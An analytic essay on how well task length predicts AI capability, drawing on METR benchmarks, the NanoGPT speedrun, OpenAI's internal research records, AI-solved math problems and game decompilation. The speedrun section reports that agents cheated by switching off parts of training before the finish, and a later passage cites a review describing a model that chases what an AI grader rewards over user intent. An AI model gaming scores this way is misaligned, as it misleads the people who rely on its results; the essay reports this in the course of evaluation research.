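In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Reading and scoring an argument probably takes a person minutes, yet the best models at the time could complete software tasks that take people many hours. This suggests that length is a poor guide to how hard tasks are for AI across these two kinds of work, as Byrnes and Scholl would expect.

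Nobody has an answer key for philosophy, which complicates scoring. If METR measured how closely a model's scores agreed with those of human experts, a model that judged arguments well but differently would lose marks, and people would have an advantage even if their judgment were no better. Still, METR evidently considers the skill important. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) used only five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research, and one was a set of rated conceptual arguments.

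Neither task isolates the effect of lacking quick feedback, because designing a test also differs from fixing a bug in subject matter, in who scores it and in how much originality it needs. To isolate that effect, researchers could give agents the same debugging job twice, once with test results after every change and once with no results until the end. People would have to do both versions too, because removing the feedback would also slow them down. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

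### Improving something that is never finished

Much research has no definite end, because a system can always get a little faster or more accurate. The rate at which AI completes such work is therefore not a meaningful measure. METR proposed using the *expenditure horizon* instead, which is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value on smaller budgets and the person is on larger ones.

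METR estimated how much work went into speedups in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Starting in May 2024, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% of speedup. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

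The AI agents started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

At METR's human rate, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%. If the highest horizon belongs to Opus 4.8, and its run used the whole $10,000, the model made nearly all of its progress with the first third of the money. Human contestants would have gained about 4% for $10,000. A month of human work would cost $25,000 and gain about 10%. So AI could compete with a person on this task for perhaps three working days, and after that it could add little.

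The agents also started after the contestants had probably used up the easy ideas. METR puts the total human effort at about $250,000. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so the average gain cost about $700 rather than $2,500. An hour's work on the same project can be much harder in its second year than in its first, and task length won't reflect this unless someone times people from the same starting point as the agents.

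The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle go into the project. He called one of GPT-5.5's optimisations the "coolest one", but most of the rest were adjustments to settings. The agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. Human contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. People seem to learn something from a failed idea that improves the next one, and agents that mostly adjust settings may not.

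These results may already be out of date, since METR did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, checks its work more reliably and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. At the same price per step, the same budget would pay for about a third more work. The extra work alone would not help much if the agent has run out of ideas, so the claim about dead ends matters more. In its September evaluation, METR gave Opus 5.5 a restricted version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

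### Whether AI is best at what computers can check

The most popular explanation for these differences is how AI models are trained. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that scored well. On this account, AI masters *checkable tasks* (those whose results can be scored quickly and automatically) early because developers can train it on similar tasks.

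The timing of recent gains is consistent with reinforcement learning having contributed to them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, appeared in 2024. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports later gains in subjects where answers are easy to verify. During 2025, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath and from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, which makes reinforcement learning a more likely cause than size alone.

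But this evidence has no comparison group. Showing that tasks computers can check benefited *more* would require equally good measurements of tasks they can't check, and those hardly exist. Epoch AI says only that uncheckable tasks "may not have seen the same speedup", and would like to add measures from outside programming and mathematics. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that the need for mechanical scoring pushes benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Being checkable makes a task easier both to train on and to measure, so progress on uncheckable tasks could be slow or just unmeasured.

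The speedrun is hard to reconcile with the explanation. A clock scores it, so AI should have been good at it if quick scoring were enough. One possible reply is that each score is expensive and noisy, as the false gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 show, so the task is less checkable than it looks. Another is that reinforcement learning makes AI good at problems like those it practised on, and the 79th record in a contest has to be something nobody has done before. Accepting the second reply means conceding quite a lot to Byrnes, since it makes novelty the obstacle and implies that AI could be late to master even a checkable task. The pattern isn't simple inside OpenAI either. Agents there succeed at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models, though the headline figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* don't compare these at equal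 length.

How much this matters for the dates depends on *transfer*, or how far the skill AI gains on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Some of it seems to. AI improved equally fast on METR's messier and cleaner tasks. It also got better at designing tests for METR, and at office writing that only a person in the occupation could grade. This doesn't prove transfer, because the messier tasks are still checkable and developers may also have trained AI on human judgments of its writing.

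Some signs point the other way. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. It also describes the model as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user intended. If that is right, training against a score can make AI worse at jobs where nobody has written the goal down. However, this is one reviewer's impression of one model, and OpenAI had released a strong model with an awkward manner before.

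Suppose AI has a 12-hour horizon on checkable tasks, doubling every 3.6 months, and a horizon a fifth as long on uncheckable ones. If transfer is good enough that both double at the same rate, uncheckable tasks reach a one-month horizon about 8 months after checkable ones. If the uncheckable horizon instead takes seven months to double, the gap is about 29 months. In this rough calculation, the pace of progress on uncheckable tasks matters considerably more than how far behind they are today. METR expects to have trouble measuring that pace.

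A direct test would take two copies of a model and give one extra reinforcement learning on only code and mathematics. Both copies would then attempt checkable and uncheckable tasks that take people equally long. If the extra training helped with both kinds of task, the explanation would still be true of the past but would matter less for forecasts. AI companies train enough models to run this test, and they have a commercial interest in the result.

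### Learning on the job and working with people

Byrnes's proposed linear algebra experiment would be the cleanest test of learning during a task. The closest test with results is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions or a stated goal, so it has to learn how each game works by trial and error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Opus 5, which took first place on July 24, 2026, scored 30.2% and solved five tasks that no earlier model had solved. The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, attributes the jump to better logical reasoning.

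So one model generation brought a twentyfold improvement at learning unfamiliar rules, which is evidence against this weakness lasting for decades. It is weaker evidence about Byrnes's lidar example, because the rules of a small game can fit into a short set of notes, whereas the lidar concepts took him weeks to form. A better test would give AI twenty related jobs on one unfamiliar system and see whether it did the twentieth better than the first. Researchers could then erase its notes and run the twentieth job again to find out how much of the improvement came from learning. Giving the same jobs to human newcomers would show whether people come to outperform AI as the weeks go by.

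Working with other people is the property that most obviously matters for the conference, but it has the least evidence. METR wrote that coordinating or competing with others "seems likely to increase task difficulty", and left it out of its tasks. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and that the goals may change as people work. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment. Other people may also sometimes make a task easier for AI. A colleague who answers questions might supply the context that agents lack, and the newer agents on the Remote Labor Index worked with a second AI that sent poor work back for correction.

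In a pilot that METR's *Notas de investigación* lists for November 30, 2026, METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Because everyone had the same task, the pilot can show how much a better model helps a researcher. To learn why one task is harder than another, METR would have to keep the AI fixed and change the task, for instance by letting half of the agents question the person who set the job and having the other half work from the written brief.

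The same experiments would be expensive with month-long projects. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on one 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. With ten projects in two versions each, timing one human attempt at every version would cost at least $160,000. That is a lot to spend on testing one property of a task, but less than METR's estimate of the human effort that went into the NanoGPT speedrun.

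## Records of AI use inside AI companies

Repeating month-long projects under controlled conditions is expensive, but AI companies already have records of their own staff giving real work to AI. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. The tasks in these reports are work that members of OpenAI's research staff wanted done, rather than tasks designed as tests.

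### How OpenAI measured success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in its researchers' sessions with coding agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the results probably overrepresent work that is easy to check. It also dropped any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

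The November report covers March to October:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures count only tasks that agents completed on their own. In September, OpenAI had also counted successes where the researcher stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some help would have completed at least 70% of them. On METR's curve, going from 35% to 70% takes 2.4 doublings of the time horizon, or about nine months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate. So it matters a good deal to the date whether the person who set the task may correct the AI along the way. (The comparison is loose, because OpenAI changed its method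 between the two reports.)

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learned which jobs agents can't do and stopped assigning them, the success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved. But researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the models' progress. OpenAI noticed in September that its staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, so these changes could have pushed the figures either way.

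### Length on real work

The table also allows a rough check of METR's length slope. Tasks in the longer group take twice as long as those in the shorter group, and their odds of failure were 2.0 times as high in March and 1.6 times as high in October. Doubling task time multiplies the odds of failure by an average of 1.8 on METR's suite, but by only 1.08 in the survey of office tasks by Mertens and colleagues.

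This supports the suspicion that the survey's format flattened its curve. When AI does the whole job, task length seems to affect success about as much inside a company as on METR's tests, at least for tasks of a few hours. However, if the classifier also estimated the human times, it may have rated a task as longer because the agent struggled with it. That would make length and failure appear linked even if they weren't.

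### Differences between activities

OpenAI reports that agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). A Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models.

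Each headline figure is a single rate for all the tasks in one activity, long and short, so the difference between 79% and 25% could come from task length. If the tasks all took people equally long, the difference would equal four doublings on METR's curve, or about 15 months. Four doublings is a factor of 16, so task length would explain the whole difference if a typical monitoring job took 20 minutes and a typical inference job took a little over five hours. This is plausible, because checking whether a training run is going well can be quick, and changing the code that serves a model to millions of users can easily take a day.

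Task length probably doesn't fully explain the differences in success rate between activities. Agents did no better at launching training runs than at tasks that take a person four to eight hours, though launching a run seems unlikely to take that long on average. Researchers may also hold agents to a stricter standard there, because a mistake in the settings can waste an expensive run. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing each activity's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks alone. Until it does, the activity figures are weak evidence that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

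The measured differences also depend on how finely one divides the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The gap between the highest and lowest is less than two doublings, or six to seven months. Broad categories average hard and easy jobs together, which makes AI's abilities look more even across tasks than they are.

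### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks records like these show that the famous charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. He puts AI's 80% horizon on tasks inside the companies at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. That chart is similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period.

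Estimates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure of roughly nine hours and 41 times as long as the Google figure of roughly six hours. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam finds that the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

The benchmark figure in this comparison is partly an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. It relies on a rule of thumb that five more points on the index double METR's 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon that Naam mentions from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. The models in use at OpenAI by October were newer, so their benchmark figure was probably higher than four hours, but nobody has measured it to within a factor of two. Lee points out that even for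 Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

Naam concedes that steady doubling would soon close even a 100-fold gap, since that takes only about seven doublings. His argument therefore depends more on his other claim, that the gap is growing. By his calculation, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict.

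OpenAI's published rates show how this can happen while success is rising fast. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, we can fit METR's formula to the rates in two ways, either letting the slope follow each month's figures or keeping it at METR's average of 0.6.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, each month's own slope | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
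| 80% horizon, each month's own slope | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, slope of 0.6 | 42 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes | 3.6 months |
| 80% horizon, slope of 0.6 | 8 minutes | 33 minutes | 3.6 months |

If the slope is fitted separately for each month, the 80% horizon hardly moves, because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, and extending that pattern down to tasks of a few minutes implies almost no improvement on them. If the slope is held fixed, both horizons grow as fast as they do on METR's tests. Two task lengths are too few to decide which slope is right, although Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 17 minutes in the table, which slightly favours the flatter slope. Either way, AI's slow progress at the 80% standard doesn't imply slow progress on long tasks, which improved the most in these records.

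### How much of the gap is real

Naam accounts for METR timing newcomers rather than insiders. He cites a difference of up to tenfold and argues that his gaps are larger. But on METR's own repair jobs, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, 16 minutes of their work is between 80 minutes and five hours by METR's standard. The remaining gap would be two- to sevenfold, equivalent to three to ten months. However, OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take. If they already assume a newcomer, the difference between newcomers and insiders explains none of the gap.

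Impossible or vague requests shorten the measured horizon most at high success rates. Suppose one request in ten is impossible or too vague for any agent to satisfy. To succeed on 80% of all requests, AI then has to succeed on 89% of the reasonable ones. On METR's curve, such requests cut the 80% horizon by more than half, but the 50% horizon by only about a fifth. If two requests in ten were hopeless, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He doesn't describe a similar adjustment for Google, which may partly explain why Google's horizon looks shorter.

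Researchers' choice of what to delegate is harder to correct for. A benchmark gives every AI the same tasks, including ones that no sensible person would delegate. Researchers can avoid hopeless tasks, which should raise the success rate, but they can also try tasks that an agent will probably fail, which should lower it. By October, according to the Russian report, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day for each researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at busy times. Somebody running four agents can tolerate two failures, so a success rate of 46% may partly reflect how little researchers lose when an agent fails.

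Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers surveyed would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than have the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. They are employees judging their own company's product, but they evidently find it useful despite the failures.

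Other errors could make the horizons look too long. TechRadar notes that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. If the classifier counted some of this work as successful, the true horizons are even shorter than Naam's.

Naam is probably right that AI does worse on ordinary company work than on benchmark tasks with the same label. But much of the 33-fold gap could come from whose time is used to measure task length and from the fragility of the 80% standard. His argument also gives no good reason to think that progress on multi-hour work has stalled. A forecaster who has only insiders' time estimates should still take the larger gap seriously.

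### Why short tasks stayed unautomated

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asked why people still wrote their own emails when the best AI systems had time horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks. Ho attributed this to the narrow range of those tasks, the low standard of reliability used to measure the horizons, and the way real tasks depend on one another.

Ho used an example from Tamay Besiroglu to show how much the choice of task matters. If researchers had measured time horizons on chess, they would have concluded that computers in the early 1990s could already do tasks that take people hours or days. Ho also cited OSWorld, where AI completed a little over 40% of the two-minute computer tasks when Ho was writing. That example is out of date, but the general point still holds for the longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0.

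Reliability is still a problem too. Ho thought that real jobs often need a success rate of 95% or more, and estimated that a system with a one-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. Today's horizons are longer, but on METR's curve a 12-hour horizon still gives 95% success only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. People now use AI heavily despite this. Researchers at OpenAI can check an agent's code or run it again, so they delegate work that they couldn't leave to the agent unsupervised. The same doesn't apply to an email to a client, which the sender can't take back.

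The essay's best examples concern missing context. AI could have written Ho's reply to a job enquiry well, but it didn't know whether he wanted the job, when he was free, or what he had discussed with the sender in person. Giving AI access to a calendar is easy, but giving it the rest might mean recording people's conversations all day, which would raise privacy problems.

This obstacle has weakened where the missing knowledge is written down. OpenAI reports that its agents are very good at solving problems with internal research systems, which a newcomer would know nothing about. Fewer people now ask for help in one of its main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. But agents can't look up what nobody has recorded. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, and a conference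 organiser's agent would similarly struggle to find out what the hosts want if the hosts haven't decided.

### From a working day to a month

The longest tasks in OpenAI's headline figures take four to eight hours, between a fortieth and a twentieth of a working month. The records are useful evidence about spread among tasks of that length. They suggest that task length predicts success on real work, and they could show how much the kind of work improves that prediction if OpenAI compared activities at equal length. Task length would have to double another four or five times to reach a month, and AI may have different weaknesses in longer projects.

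OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern" that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim does not include how often the system succeeds, and the published success rates do not cover tasks that long.

More records of the same kind would not fill the gap by themselves. Researchers rarely hand over a month-long project as a single request. They divide it up, give some pieces to agents, look at the results and decide what to do next. The classifier would classify the work as many separate tasks of an hour or a day, even if agents did nearly all of it. The program rewrite might appear in the records as two hundred successful repairs, with no sign of whether an agent could have planned the rewrite.

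The parts of a project that people still do themselves are probably the ones AI will master last. OpenAI sorts its research into six kinds of activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced in August. Tasks that nobody delegates can't count as failures, so the records leave out much of the work that AI will master last. A company whose agents succeeded at 95% of delegated tasks might still need people for every project.

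Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The measure weights tasks by human working time, so one month-long project would count as much as 56 three-hour jobs. But the share could reach 26% without any month-long projects, and it is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

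The overall pace of research also doesn't show which long projects AI can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly sped up the whole process. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. AI could produce that acceleration by doing thousands of small jobs faster.

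Companies could learn more by following whole projects. They could pick fifty that their staff expect to take a month, and record each time a person has to step in and what kind of help the agent needed. If agents needed the same few kinds of help in very different projects, an AI that no longer needed that help would become able to do many of those projects at about the same time.

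## Month-long human work that AI has and has not done

Until companies follow whole projects in this way, most of the evidence about month-long work will come from individual cases. To interpret a case, we need to know how long a person would have taken, how much help the AI had, how good the result was, and how many other attempts failed. Mathematics has fairly good records of all but the first.

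### Four thousand open problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. For 42% of the problems, the model supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

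According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the model worked with little help, mostly from a single prompt that told it to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Solutions took about three hours' worth of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A few results, including a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, needed more.

The model made progress on 9.3% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it and fully solved about 6%. The spread is measured from a tenth of the list to nine tenths, so it had barely begun in October. On METR's curve, going from 9.3% to 50% takes 3.8 doublings of the time horizon, or 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and going from 9.3% to 90% takes 27 months.

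AI could progress faster than that in mathematics, as it did on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but people already knew the answers to those problems. Some of the 4,000 may have no proof that anyone will ever find, so AI might never reach 90%.

The 9.3% is also only a rough success rate. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the 372 are "families" of related results, which may not match the original problems one to one. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI earlier announced a success rate of 45%, presumably on a different list. If so, the choice of problems can change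 the rate about fivefold.

By Leech and colleagues' count, the results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. If all 500 were on OpenAI's list, the model succeeded on 18% of the most important problems and 8% of the others. If the most important problems were also the hardest, the model should have succeeded on a smaller share of them than of the others. OpenAI may have been more willing to publish important results, or importance may be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI.

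Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released a list of the problems its model failed to solve. Without one, nobody outside the company can check whether the model failed mostly in certain branches of mathematics or mostly on problems that had already taken people the most work.

### Luck or lasting differences

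Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five AI models on 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered both significant and difficult. Each model got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Because a model that gets one try at each problem may fail some of them through bad luck, the paper also describes a smaller test with repeated attempts.

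Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| The other 63 problems | 0 of 172 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If all the problems had been equally hard, the chance of succeeding in all six attempts at a given problem would have been less than one in a million. So the results depend far more on lasting differences between problems than on luck, as they do on METR's tasks. Only three problems had both successes and failures, though more attempts might have produced mixed results on others.

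Astra may have failed on some of the 63 problems because it had to write its proofs in Lean, rather than because of the mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. An AI could have the right idea and still use up its whole budget writing the proof in Lean.

### Why nobody knows how long an open problem takes

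Nobody has solved an open problem, so the only records of time spent come from people who had not yet succeeded. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, one of the problems in the October release, and that his group was making about one breakthrough a year. Willison (2026) quotes an online commenter who had spent "thousands of hours" on another.

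These figures are lower bounds only for the people concerned, since someone else might have had the right idea in a week. The time a problem has been open is an even worse measure, because it can stay unsolved for fifty years if hardly anyone works on it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* asked the contributors of a separate set of unsolved problems how long the most capable mathematician would have to work full time on each one to have a 50% chance of solving it. The shortest estimate was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. The mathematicians emphasised that their guesses were quite possibly no better than noise. If the guesses are even roughly right, open problems differ in length by a factor of hundreds, and only some are month-long tasks. Differences in length would then explain part of the spread within OpenAI's list, as METR's curve predicts.

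One problem in Epoch AI's set shows how opinions can change after AI succeeds. It came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who could not solve it then or in several later attempts. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had rated it "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. AI solved it, and Brian planned to publish the result. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the set, having decided in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. That judgment may well be right, but if people reassess only the problems AI has solved, AI's record will seem worse than it was.

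Ngo's definition of a t-AGI does not require a completion time, because it compares AI with what an expert could produce in a month. An expert who spent a month on each of the 4,000 problems would almost certainly solve far fewer than 9%. By that standard, AI is already better than experts at solving open problems, though it falls far short of a standard that requires a 50% success rate.

AI does less well when the task includes explaining the result. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (ACS Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The proof may be correct, but people expect a month of an expert's work to end with something other experts can follow.

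### The two most famous proofs

A month before the release, OpenAI's model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1, a week before the announcement. The solution itself took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and about $15 million of computing power. OpenAI denied the allegations. If the $15 million figure is right, the proof cost at least 15,000 times as much as a typical result in the October release.

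Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes six weeks of work with Claude. Alpöge steered the search toward certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He said Claude had far surpassed him by the end. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and experts confirmed it the next day. Claude has since cut it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi.

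Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the result is in one sense far beyond a month of human work. But it doesn't show that AI can do a long project alone, because an expert directed the AI for six weeks. Epoch AI now labels such cases "human + AI" in its problem set, after seeing several problems that people probably could not have solved without AI and that AI did not solve by itself.

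These proofs also bear on whether AI will master long tasks in different fields at about the same time. In January 2026, in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He thought this was the main obstacle in mathematics, as in everything else, and would not be surprised if AI could do good mathematical research once it could do software projects of that size. Within the year, AI was doing both, as Ngo's framework would predict for two very different kinds of work.

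However, a typical result in the October release took only about three hours of computing. The model may have improved at finding ideas but not at staying coherent over a long project, which is the shared obstacle Litt and Ngo had in mind.

### Rebuilding the code of old games

*Matching decompilation* is similar to the program rewrite. Hobbyists start with a finished video game, which is a file of machine code, and write new source code that compiles to the same file. They can check the match byte by byte. Luke Street, who ran a website that tracked these projects, estimates in *Le site « decomp.dev » dédié à la rétro-ingénierie des jeux* that a medium-sized game used to take several active contributors years.

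AI became good at decompiling games during 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, Street found that early-2026 models could already use the hobbyists' tools, but their results needed a lot of human clean-up and cost too much. GPT-6 Astra could stay on task longer, follow more complex directions and write more natural code.

Volunteers began rebuilding the code of *Super Smash Bros. Melee* in July 2020 and finished after more than six years. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали* reports that progress was very slow until language models sped it up decisively, and that Astra completed the last parts. One developer said that Astra did in a day what had taken specialists months. The new code is correct in that it matches the original game exactly, but the AI's share of the work is much harder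 to judge because it started from years of human progress.

Six years is also a poor measure of the labour involved, because volunteers work in their spare time and nobody seems to have counted the hours. A game's code has many separate functions, and a volunteer can often match one without waiting for the others. To that extent, rebuilding a game is many short tasks rather than one long one, which would help explain why AI got good at it so early.

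Whether AI has mastered the job again depends on the standard. Without guidance, AI can write code that compiles to the right file but is clearly not what the original developers wrote. Many newcomers only want a version that runs on a PC, and GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* quotes Street complaining about people who rush out "half-baked, barely-functional" ones. Street wanted code that people could study to learn how the game works. AI can help with that too, but only with human guidance and review.

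Human times are even less certain for other software cases. thezvi reports that Eli Tyre spent 70 hours over two months directing Claude as it built software for him. Claude Fable estimated that the same work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours, or about 42 working months. This is an AI's estimate of the value of AI work, and it may cover several programs. Even if it is ten times too high, the software would have taken a person about four months. But Tyre spent more than a third of a working month directing Claude, so Claude was not working independently.

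A team of 1,000 Claude agents also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours, according to thezvi. This supports Ngo's view that even a project this large can be split into pieces, at least when the project is translating an existing proof. It is weaker evidence that one agent could do a month of work that can't be split.

### The examples from 2023

Famous successes are a biased sample, because people choose them after the fact. Ngo and Byrnes chose their examples in 2023, before they could know how AI would do on them. The examples included playing a long video game to completion, summarising a whole book, spending a month planning an event, and doing a month of novel engineering research.

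In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the video game *Pokémon Blue* on a livestream that an independent engineer had set up. The engineer's software turned parts of the game's memory into text and gave the model navigation tools. The model needed hundreds of hours to finish. A person needs roughly 30, which is less than a working week, so finishing even a long game is little evidence of whether AI can do month-long tasks.

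AI could summarise a book to a low standard even before Ngo and Byrnes discussed it. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries, which is the parallel method Byrnes had in mind. Its summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. In a 2024 experiment, people who had read recent novels checked summaries by newer models and found about 90% of the claims in the best model's summaries to be accurate. The readers also noticed that models left out important events and overemphasised the endings.

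Neither experiment tested AI against Ngo's stricter standard, the summary a median expert would write after a month. Getting that human baseline would be expensive, and judges would need to know the book about as well as the expert did. Byrnes's 10,000-page book would also be about four million tokens long, too long to fit in a million-token context window. An AI would have to work from notes, so it could miss connections between distant parts of the book, as a team of readers would.

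The example closest to the conference is a story reading that a group of AI agents organised in a San Francisco park in June 2025, after several weeks of work in a public experiment called the AI Village. About two dozen people came, though the agents had aimed for a hundred, and a human volunteer helped run the evening. Holding a real event meets a very low standard, and a professional with a month would have expected to do much better. But the agents were models from the first half of 2025, so their failures are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

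The engineering example, Byrnes's lidar work, is the hardest to judge. According to thezvi, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has shown promising results in hardware design and solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The model also scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, far above Claude Opus 5's result in July, though learning the rules of a small game is much easier than the lidar work.

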